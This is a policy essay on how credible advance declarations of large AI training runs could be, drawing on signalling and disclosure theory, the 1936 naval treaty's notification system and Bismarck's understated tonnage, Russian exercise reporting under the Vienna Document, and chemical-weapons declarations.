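In a private meeting, investors can't believe the company, because it would claim a large run even when it planned a small one. Nor can the regulator, because the company would always tell it the run was small. In public, both hear the same statement, so the company's two incentives to lie conflict, and it does better by being honest whatever it plans. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

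This result depends on investors' money being worth much more to a company that has a large run to spend it on. If convincing investors of a large run were worth $300 million whatever the company planned, a company with a small run would gain $300 million by lying to them and lose only $100 million with the regulator, so it would always announce a large run. When the stakes with each audience don't depend on the company's plans, mutual discipline works only if the two amounts happen to be equal.

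A message that is credible in private can also stop being credible when a second audience hears it. Suppose a company gains $20 million by telling the truth to a government office that helps protect clusters, because it then gets the right kind of help. Suppose also that a rival is listening, and that if the company is planning a small run, it would gain $60 million by making the rival think the run is large. In public, the company would give up the $20 million and lie, so neither the office nor the rival could believe it. If the right help were worth $100 million, the company would tell the truth in public and the rival would learn it too. Farrell and Gibbons describe the same two outcomes for a firm whose claims reach both investors and a possible competitor.

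They also prove that a sender who would be honest with each audience in private will be honest with both in public, but this doesn't hold in general. In a 2008 master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean added a third possible situation and found cases where private statements are credible but no public statement is. Battaglini and Makarov tested a version of the game in a laboratory for *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* and found clear evidence that adding an audience changes what the sender tells the original one.

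Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out of their model, so it describes a single announcement better than it describes quarterly reports to the same officials, who can compare a company's past declarations with what it did. A training announcement also usually has more than two audiences, including employees, customers and suppliers, and an outsider would struggle to estimate what the company stands to gain from each.

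### Facts that a company can prove

Some of what a company might declare is not cheap talk, because the company can prove it, for example with a signed contract for chips or an auditor's report on a cluster's security. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model of such evidence in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that people in this kind of model can withhold information but cannot lie.

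In these models, companies end up showing nearly everything, including unflattering documents. Suppose every company has an auditor's report that rates the security of the cluster for its next run from 1 to 5, with equal numbers of companies at each level. All of them want to look secure. If no company showed its report, outsiders would assume each was at the average level, 3. Companies at levels 4 and 5 would be underrated, so they show their reports. The silent companies are now at levels 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so those at level 3 show theirs too. The average falls to 1.5, and companies at level 2 show theirs. Only companies at level 1 stay silent, and outsiders can infer their rating from their silence.

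The argument works only if outsiders know whether a company would rather be overestimated or underestimated. This is obvious for security, but less so for the size of a run, where a regulator might take silence to mean the run is large and an investor might take it to mean the run is small.

Outsiders must also know that the company has information to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) explains why managers are reluctant to publish earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing what the firm later earns. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or has no forecast.

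The same uncertainty protects a company that stays silent about its training plans. Suppose half of the companies in the security example haven't chosen a cluster yet and so have no report. Their clusters will turn out to be at level 3 on average. If the companies with reports at levels 1 and 2 stay silent, they are hard to distinguish from the undecided ones. Out of every 100 companies, 50 are undecided, ten are hiding a 1 and ten are hiding a 2. The best estimate for a silent company is:

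(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) ÷ 70 ≈ 2.6

Companies at level 3 still gain by showing their reports, but those at levels 1 and 2 do better by keeping quiet. Silence hides a planned training run even more easily, because a company that says nothing in spring about an autumn run may well not have decided yet. A rule that makes every company state whether it has a plan, as the Commerce draft would have done for some companies, removes this innocent explanation for silence, so a company with a plan has to disclose it or lie.

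Dye pointed out in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) that managers learn about their firms partly by reading and drafting budgets. A training run also leaves such records, and an inspector could read them. They would be better evidence than a press release of what the company intended when it wrote them, but they can't prove that the company will stick to its budget. Investors face the same problem in an example from *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008), in which a firm presents an audited financial statement and an earnings forecast that its bankers have reviewed. The auditor can check the statement against the firm's records, but nobody can check the forecast until the earnings are known.

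Disclosure can also harm a company by helping its competitors, so even a company with good news may keep it private. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the federal government already faced hurdles and would probably prove insufficient as companies had more to lose from transparency (CNAS, 2025).

### Paying to be believed

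If a company can't prove its plan, it can do something that would be too expensive for a company that was bluffing. Political scientists have studied such costly signals mostly in international crises, where a government wants others to believe that it will fight. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by paying for something now, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by doing something that will hurt the leader only if they back down, such as making a public promise that voters would be angry to see broken.

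A non-refundable deposit is the simplest way for a company to sink costs. Suppose a company that intends to do a large run would gain $200 million from being believed, while a bluffer would gain $80 million. The first company would still come out ahead after paying a $100 million deposit, but the bluffer would lose money, so an audience that sees the payment can believe the plan. Any deposit between $80 million and $200 million would work. If the bluffer would also gain $200 million, no deposit could distinguish the two.

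Deposits on chips and electricity are weaker signals than this because the company gets something useful for its money. A bluffing company could order $500 million of chips and resell them at a 10% loss. It would lose $50 million, less than the $80 million the bluff brings in. It might instead keep the chips and use them to serve customers.

Spending can also give a company more reason to go ahead with a run. Once it has paid for a cluster and can't get the money back, the remaining cost of the run is lower. Slantchev makes a similar point about military mobilisation, which costs money and also commits the government that orders it. In Fearon's pure sunk-cost case, the spending doesn't affect the later choice in this way.

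A chief executive could commit the company to a training run by telling shareholders that it will start on 1 March. Keeping the promise adds no expense, but breaking it could hurt the share price and the executive's reputation. This works only if the audience notices a broken promise and cares about it. Outsiders may never find out whether a run inside a private cluster started on time, and shareholders might forgive a broken promise that made them money. Patell and Guest (2026) raise the same doubt about governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which studies how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are unsure that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

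*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), by the political scientist Kai Quek, adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's pair: installment costs, which the sender will incur in future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at once but can recover by keeping the promise. A refundable deposit is a reducible cost. Suppose a company leaves $100 million with a treaty organisation for six months and gets it back if its training run matches its declaration. At 5% annual interest, an honest company loses about $2.5 million, while one that breaks its word loses the whole deposit. For an honest company, this is a much cheaper way to be believed than a non-refundable payment, but someone has to decide whether the run matched the declaration.

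Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has applied all four kinds to AI policy. It counts public promises to test AI models as tying hands, and investment in testing facilities as sinking costs. Its examples of installment costs include long-term verification and tools that track how data centres use AI chips.

Experiments have tested whether people respond to such signals as the theory predicts. In Quek's, three of the four kinds of signal made a promise more credible only when the cost was high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low, which is encouraging for refundable deposits. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both of Fearon's kinds of signal changed how resolved a leader seemed. But how far the politicians believed a signal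 depended considerably on their general outlook on foreign policy. These studies measured belief, so they don't show that senders of costly signals keep their word more often, and they didn't test regulators or AI companies.

### What a lie would have to cost

A law can make lying expensive even when the company would never choose to bind itself. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth if:

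chance of detection × penalty > gain from lying

Suppose a company could gain $50 million by hiding the true size of a run. Even if it were certain to be caught and fined $1 million, the maximum for one violation under California's law, it would still come out $49 million ahead. Better inspections therefore can't remove the incentive to hide the run's size.

If a company would gain $50 million by lying and the penalty is $500 million, it breaks even at a 10% chance of detection. At 5%, the expected penalty is only $25 million, so lying is still profitable. Repeated filings can help an inspectorate raise the chance above 10%. If the company must repeat the same lie in four quarterly declarations, and each brings an independent 3% chance of being caught, the total chance is about 11.5%. That is just enough to make lying unprofitable, provided the $50 million is the gain from the whole deception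 and not from each quarter.

An undeclared run is harder to find than a wrong number in a declaration. If the chance of finding it were 2%, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to outweigh a $50 million gain. Some companies couldn't pay that. A start-up with only $200 million to lose would treat any larger penalty as if it were $200 million, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 25% to deter it.

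Statements about the future raise a further difficulty, because a company caught doing something it didn't declare can say that it changed its mind. If inspectors sometimes punish honest companies whose plans changed, honesty also carries a risk, and the condition becomes:

(chance of penalty if lying − chance of penalty if honest) × penalty > gain from lying

Suppose liars face a 20% chance of the $500 million penalty and honest companies face 15%. Lying then adds only $25 million to a company's expected penalty, so it is profitable again. A penalty of more than $1 billion would make lying unprofitable, but honest companies would then face an expected loss of more than $150 million just for filing. Giving inspectors access to internal plans would be a better remedy, because they could see what the company intended on the day it filed and tell a lie from a change of plan.

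The condition also assumes that the company knows its odds of being caught and weighs the penalty against a fixed gain. Patell and Guest explain that these assumptions could fail as AI becomes more powerful, because a sum that looks large now may look trivial after rapid economic growth, and the people who made a promise may change their aims or be replaced. If the gain from one hidden run rose from $50 million to $600 million, a $500 million penalty would not deter the company even if it was sure to be caught.

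## What did navies learn from declaring their building programmes every year?

In the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States agreed to tell one another every year which warships they intended to start, and then to wait four months before laying a keel. The treaty provided for no inspections and set no penalty for lying. A government that suspected a false number could complain or build more ships of its own.

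The system took effect in July 1937. Britain suspended its obligations on 3 September 1939, the day it went to war with Germany, according to a letter from the US State Department (1939), so the three governments exchanged at most three annual programmes. But several other countries joined, cheated or refused to take part, and we can learn as much from their behaviour as from the treaty text.

### The programme Britain stopped believing

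An earlier dispute had shown what a list of planned ships leaves out. Germany's Navy Law, as amended in 1908, provided for four large armoured ships a year until 1911. Although it was a domestic law, British planners could read it and count the ships authorised, which came to 13 up to 1909 and 17 up to 1910.

From late 1908 the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, received reports that German firms were ordering materials early and starting work in secret. Guns, turrets and armour took longest to make, so a yard that already had them when it laid the keel could finish the ship much sooner. The Admiralty also knew how far German industry had expanded, and feared that Germany could overtake Britain before British yards could respond. In March 1909 ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912. After a noisy public campaign, Britain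 ordered eight in one year's programme instead of four.

Germany did promise contracts for two of the 1909 ships before its parliament voted the money, and said it did so to keep prices down. But in the spring of 1912 it had nine of the ships in service, the number authorised up to 1908, so the published programme had been more accurate than the intelligence.

Historians have questioned whether the Admiralty believed its own alarm or used it to get more ships. But a sceptic in 1909 couldn't have settled the dispute by reading Germany's Navy Law. The law fixed how many ships Germany would start each year, and the dispute was about how much work was done before a ship was officially started.

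### Four months before the keel

Under the first London treaty, of 1930, governments sent each other details of a warship within a month after laying its keel. The 1936 treaty required earlier notice. Notice also mattered more by then, because Japan had walked out of the conference and the remaining powers could not agree on how many ships each might own. They limited the size of ships and guns instead, so a country could build as many 35,000-ton battleships as it could afford, provided it told the others first.

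Part III of the treaty, which NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* gives in full, set out this timetable:

| When | What the other governments received |
|---|---|
| By the end of April each year | The number of ships planned in each category, and the calibre of each ship's largest gun |
| At least four months before laying the keel | Fifteen particulars of each ship, including its dimensions, displacement, engine power, speed and guns |
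| As soon as possible after laying the keel | The date |
| Within a month of completing the ship | The date, and all the particulars again for the ship as built |
| Every January | Important alterations during the past year, and ships scrapped or otherwise disposed of |

Under the treaty, a government had to wait four months of 30 days each between handing over a ship's particulars and laying its keel. If it announced a battleship in its April programme and handed over the particulars on 1 June, it could lay the keel at the end of September. If it then decided on 1 September to fit bigger guns and told the other governments that day, the four months began again and it could not lay the keel until the end of December. Late changes were lawful, but the delay gave designers a reason to settle the ship's design before declaring it. Four months was a small part of the three or four years that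 a battleship took to build, but it is as long as an entire large training run.

Other articles were meant to make the declarations complete. No government could lay down a ship that it had never included in a programme. Each April it also had to list any ships from earlier programmes that it had not yet started but still meant to start that year, so the others could see which ships were delayed. Warships bought from abroad counted as part of the programme. If a yard was building a ship for a country outside the treaty, the government where the yard stood had to report the contract and the ship's particulars. Within a month of the treaty taking effect, each party also had to describe every ship it already had under construction.

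The fifteen particulars left out armour, so a navy could thicken a ship's belt without announcing it unless the change altered something on the list, such as the displacement. The treaty also didn't cover advance orders for guns or steel. The four-month rule applied to laying the keel, so a government could still have ordered materials early, as Britain accused Germany of doing in 1909, without breaking the rules.

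### Keeping secrets and changing course

Governments sent all this information through diplomats, and each recipient had to keep it confidential until the country that supplied it chose to publish it. So Britain could tell Washington the horsepower of a new cruiser without telling Tokyo. Navies had one less reason to leave things out, since they could describe a design to their partners and still hide it from outsiders.

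The treaty also let governments depart from their programmes under stated conditions. In wartime, a party could suspend any of its obligations if it considered its naval defence materially affected. If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the size limits, each party could exceed those limits as far as it thought its security required. Article 26 let a party depart from its programme for the current year if any other change of circumstances affected its security. Another party's building within the limits did not count as such a change, however much it built.

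A government that used either of the last two clauses had to give its reasons, consult the others and wait three months. After that, the usual four-month delay no longer applied, although the other governments still had to receive the ship's particulars before the keel was laid. A party could therefore lay down an unplanned ship 90 days after invoking Article 26, a month sooner than one it had declared in the normal way. The need to explain themselves to the others restrained governments from doing this.

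If a warship sank by accident, its owner could replace it as soon as the other navies had received the new ship's details.

### What an attaché could see and what he couldn't

Much of what governments declared was visible anyway. Naval attachés, who were officers posted to embassies, read budgets and newspapers and visited shipyards. A battleship hull sat for two years or more on a slipway, the sloping platform where it was built, and few yards had one long enough. Launches were usually public ceremonies. A competent attaché could therefore count the ships, work out roughly when each keel was laid, and estimate a hull's length and width.

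The treaty's main limit was on a ship's weight, which an outside observer could not easily measure. Naval architects measure weight by displacement, because a floating ship displaces its own weight of water. The treaty used standard displacement, the weight of the complete ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Ships do not normally go to sea in that condition, so the figure came from the designer's calculations.

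The German battleship *Bismarck* shows how much a navy could hide in this way. According to NavWeaps, her standard displacement was 41,673 tons at a draught of 28.54 feet (draught is the depth of hull under water). Fully loaded, she displaced 49,136 tons. Germany declared her at 35,000. An observer who saw her afloat and worked out her total weight would have had to decide how much of it was fuel:

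hidden weight: 41,673 − 35,000 = 6,673 tons

fuel and other load: 49,136 − 41,673 = 7,463 tons

*Bismarck*'s real excess over 35,000 tons was smaller than the load she could take on, so a ship actually built to 35,000 tons would have weighed about as much with plenty of oil aboard as *Bismarck* did with almost none.

The ship's false declared draught made her false declared weight more believable. Germany gave the draught as 26 feet in July 1936, according to Weapons and Warfare, a popular-history website. On NavWeaps' figures, each extra foot of draught around that depth corresponds to roughly 1,800 tons. At 26 feet the real hull would have displaced about 37,000 tons, only 6% more than the declared weight, which was close enough to pass a rough check.

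The shallow draught also misled the Admiralty about German strategy, because it suggested that the ship was meant for the Baltic. British planners were somewhat reassured that Germany seemed to be preparing to fight Russia there.

### The ships that were too heavy

*Bismarck* was one of several such ships. The figures below are in long tons of 2,240 pounds. All but *Bismarck*'s are rounded from estimates that naval historians generally accept, and reference works differ by a few hundred tons.

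| Ships | Declared | Actual | Excess | Limits that applied to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,673 | 19% | Anglo-German agreement of 1935; 35,000 tons per ship under the 1937 agreement |
| Germany's *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* | 26,000 | about 32,000 | 23% | Anglo-German agreement of 1935 |
| Italy's *Zara* class of cruisers | 10,000 | about 11,500 | 15% | Washington treaty of 1922 |
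| Japan's *Myōkō* class of cruisers | 10,000 | about 11,000 | 10% | Washington treaty of 1922 |
| Japan's *Mogami* class of cruisers | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% | Washington treaty of 1922; London treaty of 1930 |

None of these countries signed the 1936 treaty when Britain, France and the United States did. Germany agreed to matching notification rules in 1937, and Italy joined the treaty only in December 1938, years after it had finished the *Zara* class. Japan never took part. The cruisers are therefore evidence that navies misstated tonnage, but we can't use them to judge how reliable the advance notices under the 1936 treaty were.

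The reasons for the understated figures differed. The Washington treaty (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand) limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, and designers found it hard to fit eight-inch guns, high speed and useful armour into that weight. Some of the excess in the *Myōkō* class arose because the ships grew heavier during construction, which was as much a failure of control as a lie. The *Mogami* figure is harder to excuse, because the 1930 treaty capped the total tonnage of Japan's cruisers as well as the size of each, so a low figure per ship left room for more ships.

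Germany had a similar incentive. The 1935 agreement limited its fleet to 35% of the British Commonwealth fleet's tonnage. *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* were within the 35,000-ton limit for a battleship even at their true weight, but understating that weight made them count for less against the fleet total. If *Bismarck*'s sister ship *Tirpitz* was equally overweight, Germany understated its four largest ships by a total of about 25,000 tons, nearly enough for another *Scharnhorst* at its declared weight.

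Dockyards sometimes exposed false declarations by accident. In 1936 the *Zara*-class cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and the British staff who docked her could tell that she was well over the 10,000 tons Italy had declared years earlier. She had been in service for more than four years by then, and outsiders had not been able to check the figure closely until she was out of the water in a British dock.

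### Germany joins the exchange

Britain wanted the new rules to bind countries that had not signed them. In July 1937 it concluded separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, which took effect on 4 November (Press, *NAVAL AGREEMENT RATIFIED*, 1937). Both agreements copied the 1936 treaty's size limits and its exchange of information.

The Soviet agreement did not require Moscow to report ships that it built and kept in the Far East, according to *NAVAL TREATIES*, a contemporary report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. Hector Bywater, naval correspondent of the Daily Telegraph, explained that Japan's secrecy affected that fleet in particular, so one country's secrecy made another's declarations incomplete. Bywater still wrote, in an article in the same archive, that the new treaties would largely remove the "sinister element of secrecy" from naval preparations.

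Britain also told Germany how large it expected the British fleet to be at the end of 1942 and 1943. Germany's own limit was a percentage of British strength, so it could not plan ships for 1942 without these forecasts. The forecasts extended four years or more ahead, much further than the annual programmes did.

The exchange may have given the Admiralty particulars of every German ship, but it didn't ensure that those particulars were accurate. On 10 May 1939 an MP asked whether the Admiralty had received particulars of all the latest German ships, both building and planned. "That is so," replied Geoffrey Shakespeare, a junior minister, in Hansard (1939), the official record of Parliament. *Bismarck* had been launched three months earlier, and the Admiralty still listed her at 35,000 tons, which was too low.

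Germany had ended the exchange two weeks before he spoke. In its memorandum of 27 April, it argued that exchanging information required "open confidence" between the parties (WW2DB's translation, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, 1939). Because Britain had just guaranteed countries that Germany might attack, that confidence no longer existed. Germany said it would continue to respect the limits on ship size.

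In its reply of 28 June, printed in *Notenwechsel über die deutsch-britischen Flottenvereinbarungen* (1939), Britain took the opposite view of what declarations are for. It argued that arms races can start because one country builds a new type of ship that others must answer, or because nobody knows what the others are doing and everyone suspects the worst. In Britain's view, size limits dealt with the first cause and the exchange of information dealt with the second, by destroying "unfounded suspicions of excessive building", so bad relations were no reason to stop the exchange. Britain also complained that the agreement was due to last until the end of 1942 and did not allow either side to cancel it alone.

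Britain had the better legal case, and its account of the purpose is also persuasive, since friends have little need to reassure each other. But it overlooked the fact that, without inspectors, the Admiralty had to either trust Germany's tonnage figures or rely on its own estimates, which were poor. Germany's argument about confidence was self-serving, and its government had falsified its figures, but the argument did describe how the system worked in practice. Germany could also stop sending notices whenever it wanted, and it did so four months before the war.

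### Japan declines to answer

Japan's treaty limits expired at the end of 1936. That December, the navy minister told politicians that he intended to keep his construction plans secret. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported to Washington that the minister defended the secrecy by saying that publishing the plans would weaken Japan's defence and drag the country into a naval competition it could not afford.

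Joseph Grew, the American ambassador, also reported that the naval attachés in Tokyo thought Japan might build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons. His British colleague told him in confidence that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns. Both reports were close to the truth. Eleven months later Japan laid the keel of *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in a dock at Kure that it had screened from view.

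The treaty powers tried asking Japan directly. In March 1937 Japan declined to accept their 14-inch limit on guns, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, confirmed in Hansard (1937), and the treaty limit then rose to 16 inches for everyone. On 5 February 1938 the three governments sent Tokyo a note about "persistent and cumulative reports" that it was building oversized ships. They wrote that they would have to treat the reports as authentic unless Japan gave explicit assurances to the contrary, according to the chronology on ibiblio, an online library. A week later Japan refused to give either information or assurances, as Eden reported in Hansard (1938).

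In the models of disclosure described earlier, an audience assumes the worst of anyone who could prove something favourable but stays silent. Within days, The Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* used the same reasoning. It predicted that Britain and the United States would assume Japan meant to exceed 35,000 tons and would build larger ships themselves, forcing Japan to do the same whether or not it had intended to. It also noted that Japan was within its rights, since the Washington and London naval treaties did not bind it.

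The evidence that Japan was building oversized battleships was thin, although *Yamato* had been under construction for four months. On 8 March, the American secretary of state told his embassy in London that "there is no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship, but that Japan's refusal to give information definitely affected American security (Hull 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). French diplomats were more reluctant. They said they had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships, and they worried about how larger battleships would affect the French navy's position.

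At a late stage, the Japanese ambassador in London asked privately what assurances would be enough. Johnson set out the British answer in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. Japan would have to state that it had not built, was not building and did not intend to build ships outside the limits. It would also have to give maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and warn the other powers before departing from them. Britain was willing to give similar information in return and not to publish the figures. Nobody asked for an inspection, so Japan could have met the request with a false statement. It chose to say nothing, and British officials kept asking for some sign until the end of May, according to Papers Past's *BRITAIN'S REPLY*.

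By then Britain had already invoked the clause on ships that outsiders had authorised, built or acquired. Hull had objected that nobody could prove there were any such ships. According to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*, Britain's note cited the reports together with Japan's refusal to answer. That refusal served in place of proof that the ships existed.

On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000 tons, according to the First Lord of the Admiralty's announcement in Hansard (1938). Britain had wanted a lower figure. It said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same, according to a report in Papers Past. UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records that Germany signed a similar protocol the same day and that Italy joined in December.

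Japan's silence was only part of the reason for the larger ships. Navy General Board, a naval-history website, notes that the US Navy was considering faster battleships by late 1937 because it feared that its newest design was too slow to work with the fleet. By early 1938 it had sketches of ships of just over 49,000 tons. According to *DETAILS REFUSED*, a dispatch on Papers Past, American newspapers reported that officials took Japan's refusal to give details as a direct challenge to a "blue sky" building race. The refusal made it easier to ask Congress for money that the navy already wanted.

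### Did the declarations make any difference?

Germany and Japan offer a rough comparison, since Germany sent declarations and Japan didn't. Germany's figure for *Bismarck* was 16% below the true tonnage. Almost a year before work began on *Yamato*, the attachés in Tokyo, who had no official information, mentioned a size perhaps 20% below the truth. The British and American navies later made a worse guess, expecting ships of at least 43,000 tons. On tonnage, then, a German declaration was little better than informed gossip. But two ships are too few to generalise from, and Japan hid *Yamato* with exceptional care.

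The declarations were more reliable on facts that outsiders could check. Germany apparently left no battleship out of the exchange, and hulls nearly 800 feet long would have been hard to hide on its slipways. Britain, France and the United States voted their naval budgets in public, so their annual lists can't have contained many surprises for one another. The particulars were more useful because they gave the other navies a design's dimensions, speed and guns four months before the keel was laid. An attaché would have struggled to learn all of that so early.

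It is harder to show that the false tonnage changed a British decision. When Germany declared *Bismarck* in July 1936, Britain was about six months from laying down the first of five battleships of 35,000 tons with 14-inch guns. The Admiralty knew other countries might choose larger guns, but it kept the 14-inch guns because it needed the ships quickly and a redesign would have delayed them by about 18 months. An accurate German figure would have strengthened the case for a bigger ship but would not have shortened that delay.

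Germany would also have had less to lose from honesty as time went on. After June 1938, a battleship of 41,673 tons was within the new limit, although still above the 40,000 tons that Britain hoped others would respect. The limit had changed because of Japan. In response, Britain planned two ships of up to 40,000 tons with 16-inch guns. It laid both down in 1939 but never finished them.

The Admiralty may not have wanted to know whether Germany was telling the truth about *Bismarck*. Weapons and Warfare suggests that doubts about the ship were politically inconvenient while Britain was appeasing Hitler, and that believing Germany also saved money, because a bigger German ship would have called for a bigger British one. This motive is plausible, but the site offers little evidence that anyone in the Admiralty reasoned this way.

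Historians who have studied the British files disagree about the navy's judgement. Wesley Wark criticises naval intelligence for continuing to believe that Germany was focused on the Baltic and interpreting the evidence to fit. Joseph Maiolo gives the Admiralty more credit. In his account, it valued the agreements chiefly because they steered Germany towards a conventional fleet of battleships and cruisers, which the Royal Navy knew how to fight, and away from one designed to attack merchant shipping. If Maiolo is right, the number and type of German ships mattered more to Britain than the weight of each ship, and the German declarations were mostly true about number and type.

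## How have other advance declarations of plans worked out?

Since the naval treaties lapsed, governments and companies have also declared plans for army exercises, chemical production, nuclear tests, car output and new connections to the power grid. These declarations deserved the most trust where someone could measure the result soon afterwards, and the least where the declarer could decide what counted as one activity or could file a plan at almost no cost.

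### Army exercises in Europe

Under the Vienna Document, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) tell one another about large army exercises before holding them. The OSCE issued the current text in 2011. By 15 November each year, each state lists the exercises it plans for the following year, with their purpose, dates, area and number of troops. It sends a fuller notice at least 42 days before each one begins. A state planning an exercise with more than 40,000 troops must say so more than a year ahead. For an exercise in 2027, the deadline was 15 November 2025.

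A state must give notice of an exercise that reaches any level in the second column below. It must also invite foreign observers if the exercise reaches any level in the third column.

| | Notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in a seaborne or parachute landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

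A state must tell the others immediately if it cancels a listed exercise, and as soon as possible if it adds one. Other states can also send inspectors at short notice, but no state has to accept more than three such inspections a year.

If an exercise comes as a surprise to the troops themselves, a state need only announce it when it starts. Russia has often used this large exception. Its chief of general staff counted 24 big "snap" exercises by November 2017, and some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops, according to NATO (2017).

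The best-known dispute concerns Zapad 2017, a military exercise that Russia and Belarus held that September. They announced 12,700 troops. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks this down into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians sent to Belarus and 2,500 Russians who stayed at home. By that count, Belarus had 10,200 troops on its territory, enough to require notice but too few to require observers, and it gave notice. Russia gave none because the 2,500 troops on its territory were too few to require it.

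Russia was running other drills at the same time, which it regarded as domestic and separate. The Vienna Document applies its thresholds to troops in the same exercise under a single operational command, so the dispute was over whether the drills had one commander and one purpose. NATO argued that they did, because together they rehearsed a war between states. It also quoted the head of the Russian army, who said afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise".

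In October 2017, NATO contended that nearly 100,000 troops had taken part in Zapad-2017, from the Arctic to eastern Ukraine, as Nordwall (2017) reported in *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*. Russia's ambassador disputed NATO's counting method. By December, NATO's estimate had fallen to between 60,000 and 70,000. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, cites two independent estimates of 45,000 and 48,000 and finds no visible evidence for the figure of 100,000. He notes that nobody outside the planning staff can be sure which drills belonged to Zapad. If Russia counted NATO's exercises as generously, many small, unrelated ones would look like a single huge one.

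The more detailed of the two estimates put about 23,000 Russian troops in the areas officially reserved for Zapad. Belarus said that about 3,100 Russians were on its territory, which leaves roughly 20,000 on the Russian ranges, where Russia had announced 2,500. If the estimate is even half right, Russia undercounted the troops in the exercise it declared, regardless of whether other drills should also be counted as part of Zapad.

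The figures for Belarus were much more accurate. Belarus declared 10,200 troops on its territory and reported 10,175 near the end, while NATO estimated about 12,000. Belarus had also invited observers from many countries, though its troop numbers did not require it to. It may have been more honest than Russia anyway, since it wanted calm relations with its neighbours, but the observers would also have made it harder to hide a large number of undeclared troops.

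NATO's table of earlier exercises suggests a habit. These are the ones for which it gives both an announced figure and an estimate:

| Exercise | Military district | Announced | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | North Caucasus | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | Western | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Tsentr 2011 | Central | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Zapad 2013 | Western | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | Eastern | 100,000 | 155,000 |
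| Tsentr 2015 | Central | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Southern | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Western | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

The estimates are somewhat doubtful. The 40,000 for 2008 is also NATO's figure for the force that invaded Georgia a few days after the exercise, and the estimate for Vostok 2014 was well above its announced size even though the Vienna Document did not apply there. The announced figures are better evidence. Russia announced 95,000 or 100,000 troops for exercises in the Central and Eastern districts, which NATO says the rules don't cover. In the west and south, where the rules do apply, every annual exercise from 2008 to 2017 had an announced size between 8,000 and 12,700, below the 13,000 that would have brought observers.

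Russia, which had once understated its exercises to keep observers out, later apparently overstated one to look strong during a costly war. AFP's *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills* (2025) reports that President Putin gave that figure during Zapad 2025, while Belarus had spoken of only 7,000 for its own stage. Lithuania's State Security Department, the VSD, put the total at no more than 30,000 and thought Putin had exaggerated to deter Russia's adversaries. A Lithuanian deputy minister had given the same figure a month before the drills, according to the Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*. Recipients who multiplied Putin's figure by five to correct for Russia's past understatement would have greatly overestimated the size of the exercise.

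Nobody could do much about either kind of misstatement. *Dealing with the Russian Bear*, from the Italian research institute IAI, explains that the Vienna Document is a political agreement, so ignoring it does not break international law. In 2016 Russia blocked a revision of the document. One proposal at the time would have lowered the notice threshold from 9,000 troops to 5,000. When European officials called for compliance in 2025, Russia replied in a statement circulated by the OSCE (2025) that it had met its commitments "in good faith" over many decades.

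Cutting the threshold to 5,000 would have caught some smaller exercises, but it would not have stopped a general from declaring one exercise as five separate ones. The drafters needed a stricter test of when simultaneous drills count as one, such as whether they share headquarters, supplies or dates. A compute threshold needs the same kind of test because a developer can also split up a training run.

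### Chemical plants that declare next year's production

Many chemicals that can be turned into weapons are also used to make plastics, inks or pesticides. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets industry make these chemicals but requires governments to declare what plants in their countries have made and what they expect to make. Governments send the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also sends inspectors to plants.

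The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains the weapons and their closest ingredients. Plans for the few facilities that may make them are due at least 90 days before the year begins (OPCW, 2020). Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have large ones. Plans for both are due 60 days before the year begins, according to OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025). For 2025, the two deadlines fell on 2 October and 1 November 2024.

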